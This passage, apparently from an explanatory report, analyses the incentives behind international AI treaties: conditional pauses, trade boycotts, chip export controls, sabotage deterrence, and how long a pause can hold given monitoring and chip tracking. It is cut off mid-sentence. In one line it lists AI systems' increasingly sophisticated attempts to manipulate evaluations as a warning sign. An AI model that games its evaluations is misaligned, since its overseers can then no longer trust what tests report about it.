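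A treaty can also require a pause only when there is evidence of danger. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that regulates any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would audit these models during development, and governments would pause any that the institutes judged too dangerous. Developers could otherwise keep building. A government that thinks the risk is small would expect to give up little by signing, so its C is higher than under a moratorium.

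The audit is the weak point. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make tests of AI systems valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that rewording a question can change the result. A government that wanted to keep building could always dispute an unfavorable result.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, also advises the two countries to negotiate when to slow down rather than how fast to develop AI. Her warning signs include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing power. Specified work would slow or stop when these signs appeared, before anyone reached the dangerous capability. But the signs would normally appear first in the leading country. If only that country had to slow or stop, the follower would get time to catch up, so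 the leader would probably insist that the rule apply to both.

### Shutting outsiders out of the market

Members of the Montreal Protocol stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and stopped buying products containing those chemicals from them. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions changed the payoffs. An outsider lost little trade while few countries belonged, but once most belonged, it lost most of its market and did better by joining. Eventually every country joined.

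The ten-developer example shows the same tipping point. Suppose each signer refuses to do business with outsiders, which costs every outsider 0.5 per signer.

| Others who have signed | Payoff from staying outside | Payoff from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6.5 |

Once more than five developers have signed, the rest want to join, and once all ten are in, none would leave. The boycott cuts the payoff from racing while the other nine abstain (T) from 9 to 4.5, below the 6.5 for staying in. A minimum-participation clause set at seven would get the treaty past the tipping point. But lost trade usually hurts both sides. If the boycott also lowers each signer's payoff by 0.5 per outsider, the tipping point rises from five signers to seven.

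Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a scheme of this kind for AI in 2023. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, an International AI Organisation would certify countries that enforce its safety standards, and a certified country would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If the United States and China both adopted the scheme, other countries would have a strong reason to sign.

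A ban on AI trade would put much less pressure on the United States and China themselves, because they have already closed much of their AI trade with each other. China has not approved any American model, and American companies officially refuse Chinese users (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*). American businesses do use Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. Chinese models account for more than a third of companies' AI use through OpenRouter, a service that offers many models. A ban would therefore hurt customers in the country that imposed it, and it would be hard to enforce against copies that people already have.

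The ozone treaty had another advantage that AI lacks, because abstaining was already the dominant strategy for the largest economy. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion at a cost of $21 billion, and that the country would gain even if no other country cut its use of the chemicals. The trade restrictions were therefore needed only to persuade other countries.

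In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus calculated how large a trade penalty would need to be to make countries cooperate on climate change. In his model of 15 regions, club members adopt a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on everything they import from non-members. Without a tariff, regions hardly cooperate at all. With a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brings in nearly every region. At $100 a tonne, membership costs so much that even a 10 per cent tariff can't keep every region in the club.

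For AI, the expected gain from leading matters more than the cost of compliance. A country that sells a fifth of its output to club members loses about 0.6 per cent of its income to a 3 per cent tariff if its exporters absorb the whole tariff. If its government expected leadership in AI to add 5 per cent to national income, the tariff would have to be 25 per cent to offset that gain. Nordhaus also leaves out retaliation. China can restrict the rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centres depend on Chinese components, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

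### Withholding chips

Denying chips to an outsider slows it down and costs it money. A slower racer is less likely to win whether or not its rivals hold back, so both its T and its R fall. MIRI's draft would therefore put export controls on AI chips and the inputs for making them.

The United States already has such controls on China, but their effect is shrinking. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Nvidia's H200, released in 2024, was still about 30 per cent more powerful than the best Chinese chip, and that Huawei did not expect to match it until late 2027. But Chinese suppliers were on course to take nearly 80 per cent of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Chinese companies have also rented American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. A US rule announced in November targets that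 practice, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*.

Export controls may even encourage the work they are supposed to slow. Sun (2026) argues in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that companies short of resources have more reason to follow the Chinese government's priorities.

The present controls have a more basic fault as an incentive to sign a treaty, because they apply whether or not China agrees to anything. A penalty affects the decision to sign only if signing ends it. Amodei's proposal has the same fault. He asks for restraint but also wants tighter chip controls and a democratic lead "as large as possible", so China would face the controls with or without an agreement.

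Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* says Washington could bargain over export controls, enforce them robustly, or, more probably, do something in between. If Washington lifts the controls in return for trade concessions, it can't later offer to lift them in return for restraint on AI. It has already agreed to sell H200s to China subject to a 25 per cent tariff, according to Tech Trenches' *Why the US Wants an AI Deal With China*, a blog post that relies on press reports. Beijing told its companies to pause their orders, so access to chips may be worth less to China than Americans assume.

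### Benefits for members only

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 entitles countries that give up nuclear weapons to civilian nuclear technology, under inspection, and commits the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament. This raises C for the countries that hold back. It also raises S, since they keep their reactors even if a neighbour builds a bomb.

About 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology agreed to sell it to India even though India had not joined, which weakened the advantage of membership.

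Scholefield and colleagues list similar benefits for an AI treaty, including a joint research laboratory and a share of AI resources for countries not at the forefront. In the ten-developer example, a benefit worth more than 2.5 to each signer would make signing the best choice whatever the others did. But computing power and technology are most valuable to the countries with the least of them, whose restraint matters least. The leading countries already have both and would have to supply most of what is shared.

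The reward is also harder to separate from the danger in AI than in nuclear power. Reactor fuel is not normally suitable for a bomb, so a supplier can provide it and watch for attempts to enrich it further, but the chips that run an approved AI system can train a more powerful one.

MIRI's draft treaty would let members use existing AI on chips that inspectors monitor. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Countries that join could also receive security and access to AI infrastructure, while those that refuse could face sanctions and visa bans.

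The prohibition would cover more than superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the permitted computing power. MIRI chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount. A low limit also lowers C for governments that hope to gain from better AI. The draft's supporters accept that loss because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, but they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

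### Penalties and rewards

A penalty for breaking a treaty lowers T, the payoff from racing alone, by the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that the violator incurs it. In the prisoner's dilemma with a 5 per cent risk, racing alone is worth 0.50 more than mutual restraint. If the other members have an even chance of catching a violator, the penalty must exceed 1, the value of winning the race, to outweigh that gain. It must also take effect before the violator wins, because a state with a decisive advantage might refuse to accept it.

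The easiest penalty to carry out is to end the treaty and start racing again. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that the new race could be worse than the one the treaty stopped. Members that still have large stocks of chips could suddenly use them all on methods the treaty had banned. The threat of such a collapse might deter cheating, but it would also make any cheating that did happen more dangerous.

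Developers can penalize and reward each other, so these incentives don't have to come from governments. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using the race with a near finish described earlier. Some safe developers slow down a rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for instance by refusing to work with it. Others speed up a rival that was safe, perhaps by sharing staff or knowledge. Either action also slows the developer that takes it.

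In that race, developers would all be better off playing safe at any risk of disaster above 33 per cent, but safe development spreads only above 78 per cent. Punishment can close this gap. If it stops the unsafe developer completely, developers who punish can outcompete unsafe ones at any risk above 33 per cent, even if punishing stops them too. If it cuts the unsafe developer's speed by three-quarters, the limit is about 56 per cent, according to the model's formulas.

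A reward helps only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. One that speeds up the recipient by 3 and slows the giver by 1.5 lowers the limit from 78 to 44 per cent. Few developers give rewards for long, because those who accept them and give nothing back do better.

When the risk is below 33 per cent, effective punishment slows work that is worth the risk in the model, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk is unknown and punishment once it is clearly high.

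That advice suits the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. If a disaster would harm everyone, a 30 per cent chance of one is hardly acceptable, and a government that doesn't know the risk has less reason to fear slowing development too much. Rewards that speed up safe developers could also bring dangerous systems sooner if "safe" work still carries some risk.

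### Threatening to sabotage a breakout

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a deterrent that needs no treaty. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They recommend making it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

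The threat of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the example with a 5 per cent risk, suppose sabotage has an even chance of stopping a breakout and restoring mutual restraint, and that a violator who is stopped loses 1 in ruined equipment. T then falls from 0.50 to −0.25, and S rises from −1.40 to −0.70 because the actor that held back can now defend itself. C stays at 0 and R at −0.45. Since T is now below C, neither actor wants to race if the other abstains.

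Sabotage is worth attempting only if it is unlikely to start a war. If a war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe (a loss of 9), the actor that held back should sabotage its rival only if it thinks the chance of war is below about 8 per cent. Otherwise the threat of sabotage is a bluff, and T returns to 0.50 for a rival that realises this.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as nuclear deterrence does. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned it soon after the paper appeared, as did Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025). Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, AI progress is gradual and often secret, and nobody has agreed which advance would justify an attack. A state might strike too late, or strike a project that posed no threat. If a rival has copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere,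 destroying a data centre may only delay it.

The threat of attack also does little to make states careful, because a state that expects an attack has reason to hide its work, spread it out and finish quickly. MIRI's draft treaty allows disruption against countries that haven't joined, but this threat is more believable against a small country than against the United States or China, which could fight back.

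### When the leader would join

A leader has the most to lose from a treaty that treats everyone equally. *International Security Applications* sets out a simple test of whether it should join. An equal treaty is worth 1 to each of two states, and winning a race is worth U. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe, which happens with probability d. A state whose chance of winning the race is P should join if

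U(1 − d)P < 1

In the example, winning is worth U = 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is d = 10 per cent, so a state should join the treaty if its chance of winning is below 74 per cent. The report suggests that a state with an 80 per cent chance might also join "given plausible values". It would not join with the example values, because racing would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, compared with 1 for joining. It would join if the risk of catastrophe were above about 17 per cent, or if winning were worth less than about 1.39.

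The values used earlier gave a threshold of only 6 per cent for the same state. They made a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good. Here it is only twice as bad, since a state gains 0.5 by winning and loses 1 in a catastrophe. Above a risk of 33 per cent, even a state that was certain to win would join. (The report gives this limit as 1/U, or 67 per cent, but its inequality implies 1 − 1/U.)

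The follower could make up the difference with concessions, such as a larger share of the benefits or more say over the rules.

| Leader's chance of winning | Race worth to leader | Race worth to follower | Concession the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.81 | 0.54 | None |
| 80% | 1.08 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 1.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

A follower facing an 80 per cent favourite could concede 0.08 and keep 0.92, more than three times what it expects from a race. If a concession is worth as much to the state receiving it as to the state making it, some bargain is possible whenever the total value of the race, U(1 − d), is below the treaty's total value of 2. With U at 2.5 and the same risk, the race is worth 2.25, and no concession could satisfy both states.

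Threats to slow the follower can also make the leader less willing to sign, because a leader that believes its controls will win the race has little reason to trade them for a treaty. The table shows that if chip controls raised the leader's chance of winning from 80 to 95 per cent, the follower would be keener to sign but the leader would need more than three times the concession.

Some observers think the United States could slow down without a treaty. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. If a slower leader leaves followers less to copy, as in Gan's model, S is higher for the United States than advocates of racing suppose. But if the United States slowed down without a treaty, China would have less reason to sign one,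 because it would get American restraint without giving anything in return.

### What an offer to China would have to contain

Chinese critics of a slowdown say it would preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, called the American debate a way to pressure China and predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, said companies were using talk of risk as a cover for protecting their investments. Both spoke to the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik repeated their remarks in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026). The coverage shows which argument Beijing is willing to promote, though state media are poor evidence of American motives.

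In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an American columnist recalls hearing a similar objection in person from a counterpart in Beijing. When he described how long Washington and Moscow took to start cooperating on nuclear weapons after 1962, the counterpart replied that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

The objection makes sense even for a government that fears AI. A treaty that froze the gap would be worth less to China than an equal one, say 0.5. If China has only a 20 per cent chance of winning a race, the race is worth 0.27 and it should accept the treaty. If it thinks its chances are even, the race is worth 0.68 and it should refuse. According to a Stanford report cited by Sputnik, the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models is 2.7 per cent, so China may well think it has nearly caught up.

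Disagreement about who is ahead can make any bargain impossible. If the United States thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and China thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, the United States would want a payoff of 1.08 from a treaty and China would want 0.95. Together they would want 2.03, slightly more than the total of 2 that a treaty provides.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) accept that China will not agree to permanent second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. The threat would lower what China expects to gain from refusing, but throttling has to end when China signs, because otherwise China would still be in second place under the treaty.

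If both countries slow down equally, the American lead survives. An offer could answer the objection by setting the same ceiling for both, which would let China catch up. Under MIRI's low limit, neither country could train a new model as large as those it already has. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement gives up the American lead. The United States therefore has more reason to refuse a shared ceiling than any other term, even though that term would do the most to win over China.

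China would also need a share of control. MIRI's draft makes the United States and China the first members of the council that governs the agreement. *International Security Applications* discusses a technical way to share control, in which AI chips would accept new rules only if every major state approved them. That would protect China from rules written against it, but any of those states could also block an urgently needed rule.

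Before the September 2026 summit, China's clearest request was for looser export controls, and it had separately asked for access to advanced memory chips, according to Tech Trenches. The United States could grant both requests for permitted uses in monitored data centres, on condition that China kept to the treaty's limits. It could not easily take the chips back if China left the treaty, so it would have reason to deliver them in stages. China could likewise tie each new limit on its developers to the next delivery. Each country would then have less to lose before it saw whether the other kept its word.

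## Verification and the time left to respond

Delivering chips in stages protects a country only if it can verify, through inspectors, sensors or spies, whether its rival is keeping to the treaty. How good this verification has to be depends on which game the two countries are playing.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would race even with proof that its rival was complying, so verification has to make cheating worse for a country than restraint. In the earlier example with a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, a country gets 0.50 by racing alone, 0 from mutual restraint and −0.45 from a mutual race. If getting caught leads to a mutual race, cheating loses its advantage once the chance of getting caught reaches 53 per cent.

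In a stag hunt, an actor does not want to cheat an honest rival, so verification only has to make it confident enough that its rival is abstaining too. In the example with a 20 per cent risk, it needed to be 44 per cent confident. Suppose it starts out 30 per cent confident, and its inspectors would spot a secret race 46 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 44 per cent and it can abstain.

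### The price of catching a breakout

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* works out how much verification a pause needs when a leading country and a follower are in a prisoner's dilemma. Survival adds 1 to each country's payoff, and strategic control of AI adds another 4. If both countries make the same choice, each can expect half of that control. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2.

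| Result for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances alone (T) | 20% | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Mutual pause (C) | 10% | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Mutual race (R) | 40% | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Pauses alone (S) | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m, which is the rate at which monitoring exposes a secret programme, in findings per month. If the follower refuses, both countries race. If it accepts, each country pays 27 × m for the monitoring and then either pauses or advances in secret.

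A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, w, the number of months in which a country can still answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. The chance of a finding in that time is 1 − e^(−mw). The country that was pausing then restarts its own programme, because a mutual race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. A cheat therefore gets 1.0 if the monitoring catches it in time and 3.2 if not. Pausing is at least as good as cheating if

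2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2e^(−mw)

which means that mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Gan calls this number the breakout temptation.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the pause, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. That limits m, the rate of findings, to 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. Dividing the temptation by this limit gives the shortest workable response window, 6.89 months. With any less time, monitoring good enough to deter a breakout would cost each country more than it gains from the pause.

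At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch the stationary leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. (Gan simply assumes that the follower also has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader.) Deterrence then requires only 0.032 findings a month. Monitoring that weak would take 31 months on average to expose a breakout and would catch only 32 per cent of breakouts in time, but it is enough because a cheat risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

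That standard assumes that a government considering cheating calculates correctly. A government that broke out anyway, perhaps from overconfidence, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Reducing that to 10 per cent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times the rate the two countries would pay for.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have paid for the monitoring, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Monitoring has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so the countries need assurance as well as deterrence. At 0.032 findings a month, a country gains nothing by pausing rather than cheating if its rival pauses, and loses by pausing if its rival races, so it should pause only if it is certain that its rival will too. At 0.045, it needs to be only about 52 per cent confident of that, and the pause is still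 worth about 1.3 to it after costs.

### Why the window shrinks

Both countries stop capability research during the pause but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in Gan's model. The follower stays just as far behind in capability, but the later it launches a secret programme, the more chips the programme has and the less time it needs to catch up. The leader then has less time to respond, so it needs more frequent verification findings.

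| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window to respond falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race, which has a payoff of 1.0, than pay for enough monitoring. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, calls for a five-year pause.

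Halving the cost of monitoring extends support to month 31.8. By then so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that both countries would restart before a breakout could succeed. Doubling the cost raises the shortest workable window to 13.8 months, which rules out an agreement from the start. Support ends at month 10.9 if the leader takes two months to restart after a finding, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a treaty that also froze both countries' stocks of chips would keep it from shrinking in this model.

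Gan's other remedy is to make the pause safer. If both countries commit to the same safety research and let each other check it, the pause becomes more valuable and a breakout less tempting. In Gan's example, this lowers the risk during a pause from 10 to 6.8 per cent and extends support for the pause to month 25.5.

Rivals that are nearly equal have less time to respond. The follower in the main example relies heavily on the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as it catches up. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader and made all its progress through its own research would close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months. In that case, a pause could not begin unless monitoring cost half as much.

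If the countries are exactly level, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. No agreement is possible if a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough, but if it takes 12 months, support for an agreement lasts until month 12.4. A shared ceiling that let China catch up would therefore leave each country less time to respond to a breakout by the other.

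All these dates depend on assumed values. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also assumed. The risks in the game are milder than those in Gan's simulation of AI development, where a race between the two countries carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month mutual pause carries 2.3 per cent. With the simulation's risks, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and support then lasts only until month 10.4. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, a pause brings less benefit and support ends at month 0.1.

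The game also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking a paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start does overtake the leader, but a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still finishes first. If finishing first is all that matters, the follower's breakout achieves little, so the leader can respond slowly without losing the race. The short window matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for instance because it lets the follower attack.

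### Models that rivals cannot see

In Gan's game, monitoring may miss a breakout altogether. In an extension of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh consider a company that always learns what its rival has built, but only after a delay, L, when the rival deploys it. Both companies pace until one sees that the other has sped up, and then both race.

A company that speeds up therefore gets a head start for the whole delay. If safety advances at rate g, the company's lead is L(1 − g), which a rival racing at the same speed can't close.

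If the hazard is below the lower of the two cutoffs described earlier, pacing fails however short the delay is. Above the upper cutoff, it can survive any delay. Between them, it survives only up to a certain delay, at which breaking away is worth exactly as much as pacing. For a constant hazard and the earlier values (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and r = 3), Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives these limits:

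| Hazard | Longest delay that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | No limit |

If racing companies doubled their profits every year, one unit of time in this table would be about 17 months. The limit would then be about six weeks at a hazard of 0.6, six months at 0.8 and ten and a half months at 0.9.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest embedded evaluators, outsiders of the kind Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic. Evaluators could nearly eliminate the delay before rivals learn of that progress, but only if they may tell rivals what they see, because reporting only to the company's management doesn't shorten the delay.

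This extension assumes that a model poses no danger until its developer deploys it. But a company may give a powerful system risky work to do internally long before then, which is another reason to look inside companies.

### What inspection gives away

A country may refuse inspectors even if it has nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model a state that might arm and a rival that wants to monitor it. An agreement can work only if monitoring reveals enough to deter the first state from arming, but not so much that the rival would rather use the information to attack, or to build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

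In their model, some agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. Agreements fail because inspectors also learn where a base is vulnerable or how weak an army is, and the monitoring state can't commit to ignoring that information.

A small addition to Gan's example shows how the two requirements can conflict. Inspections have to catch 32 per cent of breakouts to deter them. Suppose what inspectors learn also helps their own country if it abandons the pause and races, adding 0.4 to its payoff of 1.0 for every 10 percentage points of detection. Once detection reaches 37.5 per cent, the payoff from racing is 2.5, the same as from the pause. The inspections therefore have to catch between 32 and 37.5 per cent of breakouts. If the gain is 0.5, the upper limit falls to 30 per cent, which is too low to deter breakouts,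 so no level of inspection works.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and acknowledges leaving out the harm it can do to security. Coe and Vaynman count that harm and treat the inspection budget as negligible compared with the cost of arming or war. If Coe and Vaynman are right, cheaper inspections would do little to prolong a pause, and methods that protect secrets would do much more.

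Their evidence comes from three periods that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the outside world, which contributed to the war in 2003. (Iraq did plan to resume the programmes once sanctions ended, so the suspicion was not baseless.)

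Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers limited the building of large warships, which they could count through spying, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor without entering the other's territory. The superpowers agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they thought the risk to their secrets was small, as with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can also persuade rivals to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

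Coe and Vaynman expect agreements to be hardest when the restricted activity resembles civilian work and takes place close to other secrets. AI development has both problems. The same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model, and they hold the models and code that a developer most wants to protect. Inspectors who learned the leader's methods could help the follower catch up, which would shorten the time left to respond. A list of data centres would also help anyone planning the kind of sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes.

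Large data centres, like warships, are hard to hide. It is harder to check what happens inside them without exposing it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would prove that a country is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make this possible.

### What inspectors could check today

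To verify a limit on AI development, it helps to know where the chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting models can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its longer study. The location of new chips is the easiest to establish. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect that governments could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms supply the high-speed memory they need. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at these few sites.

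Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, and they don't cover consumer graphics chips. They are also less confident about chips that people already own. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the companies. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch has located the buildings that house only 15 per cent of the total, though it looked only for large, visible sites.

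Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Ten thousand chips is about 600 times the number that MIRI's draft treaty would allow outside monitored facilities. If each chip performed a typical 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a hidden centre with 10,000 of them could reach the draft's limit for a training run in about three days. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as developers need less computing power to build dangerous systems.

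If governments tracked all new chips, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty began. That is a reason to start tracking before there is a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls as a trial. It describes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It also proposes measuring how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, the response time gives a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Nobody yet uses this method to check exports, but existing technology could support it.

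Inspectors could also visit data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an AI auditing framework whose strictest level includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware, and continuous monitoring for deception. The framework describes that level as not yet feasible.

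If inspectors can't tell what chips are doing, they can have the chips switched off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort because an operator can cut power to a whole facility from one point. Governments could therefore verify a complete halt sooner than a limit on how chips are used. But they would gain less from a halt than from a treaty that lets most work continue.

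### What engineers still have to build

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check large AI projects (those using thousands of chips for several months). Three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. These need relatively little preparation, but their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. It is therefore uncertain whether they would catch even the 32 per cent of breakouts that Gan's example requires.

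Two more methods use separate devices attached to the chips. A network tap would record the data that chips exchange, and sensors would measure physical signals such as power use. The country running the chips would declare what work the chips were doing. A small computing cluster that both countries trusted could then repeat samples of that work and compare the results with the record. Inspectors would use the power readings to check whether the chips had also done undeclared work. They would not need to take the models or data away.

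Rerunning a small sample of recorded work might be enough to catch a cheat. If 1 per cent of the record contained forbidden training, rerunning 39 randomly chosen pieces within the response window would have a 32 per cent chance of finding some of it, and rerunning 459 would have a 99 per cent chance. This assumes that the record is complete and that rerunning forbidden work always exposes it, and engineers can't yet guarantee either. The same AI computation can give slightly different results each time, and a cheat could design code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade these devices until researchers make substantial progress.

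The devices also need to avoid false alarms. Gan's game and Coe and Vaynman's model both assume that every finding is true. If a system had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, a 36-month pause would have a 30 per cent chance of at least one. Under Gan's rules, one finding is enough to restart the race.

Current prototypes are small, and a method that works on one chip or one rack may fail across a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot system for repeating declared work, which covers a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing is letting a government-funded team try to defeat verification methods on racks of H100 servers, and the team publishes its failures as well as its successes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)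 gives a schematic design for a device to record the data entering and leaving a cluster. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current drawn by an H200, including cases where training was hidden among work declared as serving customers.

The sixth method builds verification into the chips. It would give inspectors the clearest view of how people use them, but both countries would have to trust whoever designed and made the chips. Owners might also have to replace chips that lack secure features, so this method is likely to take longest. Devices outside the chip could instead work with existing hardware.

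Baker and colleagues give no dates for solving the problems they list, and say progress will depend on funding, pilot projects and attempts to break the systems. Amodo, which has an interest in promoting the field, traces it to a paper published in 2020, so the field has taken about six years to reach a one-rack pilot. More money could speed up much of the remaining work, but Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some methods need "serial time", because some steps can't begin until others finish. A treaty signed before this work is complete would have to rely mainly on chip records, site visits and informants, and on switching off any chips whose use nobody could verify.

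## How people, companies and governments have behaved

The models describe what an actor should do given its payoffs and its beliefs about its rivals. Real players may choose differently, and researchers have begun to test this by having people, and later AI systems, play out a race.

### People in an AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (who also led the evolutionary studies described earlier) recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without seeing each other's choice. Safe development moved a company forward by one step, and unsafe development by one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more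 in the round, whatever the rival did.

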